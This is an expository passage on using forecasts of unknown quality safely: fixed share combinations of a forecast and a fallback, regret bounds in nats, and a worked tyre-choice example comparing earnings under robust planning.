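When mistakes are severe, a forecast can still be useful if it can only make the system more cautious. For example, a forecast of frost could lower the robot's speed limit, but a forecast of mild weather wouldn't raise the limit until a thermometer confirmed the temperature. A wrong forecast would then waste some time but wouldn't create a new danger.

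### A forecast with a fallback

A system can rely partly on a forecast. In *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026), an investor with predictions of unknown quality can follow them, do the opposite, or take a safe option. The method runs the fixed share algorithm over these three choices at several switching rates and combines the results. Its guarantee is relative to any sequence of the three choices, so it covers predictions that are good for a year and misleading afterwards.

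Fixed share adds little loss when switches are rare. Suppose an operator uses it to combine two predictors, a forecast and a fallback, with a switching rate of 0.001. Over 1,000 rounds, the combination loses at most 1.7 nats more than whichever predictor is better overall. If the forecast is better for the first 600 rounds and the fallback for the rest, the combination loses at most 8.6 nats more than someone who knew exactly when to switch. If the forecast was worse than the fallback by 0.1 nats a round after it failed, keeping it for the last 400 rounds would have added 40 nats of loss.

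A learned transition matrix can have a fallback too, because Mourtada and Maillard's bound holds for any matrix. In the example with six predictors, the operator could divide half of the shared weight according to the learned matrix and the other half equally. The bound would then fall from 74 nats to 63 if the learned matrix always gave the right successor a probability of 1, and rise to 81 if it always gave it a probability of 0.

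Forecasts also work well with robust planning, because they can move the centre of the set while the planner's caution determines its width. Suppose a weather service divides the tyre operator's clear days into two groups. On two-thirds of them it forecasts a 3% chance of bad weather the next day, and on the other third a 24% chance, which averages to the usual 10%. The operator again allows for errors of ten points, so the worst cases are 13% and 34%. Only the second is above the 15% threshold, so the operator fits normal tyres after low-risk days and winter tyres after high-risk ones. The table shows average earnings on the day after a clear day.

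| Tyres | Service is exactly right | Both chances are ten points higher | Service is worthless and the chance is always 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always normal | £88.00 | £76.00 | £76.00 |
| Always winter | £83.00 | £81.00 | £81.00 |
| Chosen by forecast and margin | £91.00 | £82.33 | £77.67 |

The combination beats both fixed choices if the forecast is right, and if it is wrong by as much as the operator allowed for. It does worse than winter tyres only in the last column, where the true chance on low-risk days is 17 points above the forecast.

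A fallback that learns from results can then take over. Suppose the operator runs fixed share with a switching rate of 0.01 on the low-risk days, comparing the service's 3% with a pessimistic predictor that always predicts 20%. If 20% is right, the pessimistic predictor takes about 20 such days to catch up. Using normal tyres during that time costs about £100 more than using winter tyres, a small loss for a forecast that earned an extra £8 a day while it worked. But about four of those 20 days will have bad weather. This is acceptable if bad weather on normal tyres means losing £20, but if it means an injured pedestrian, the operator should fit winter tyres from the start.
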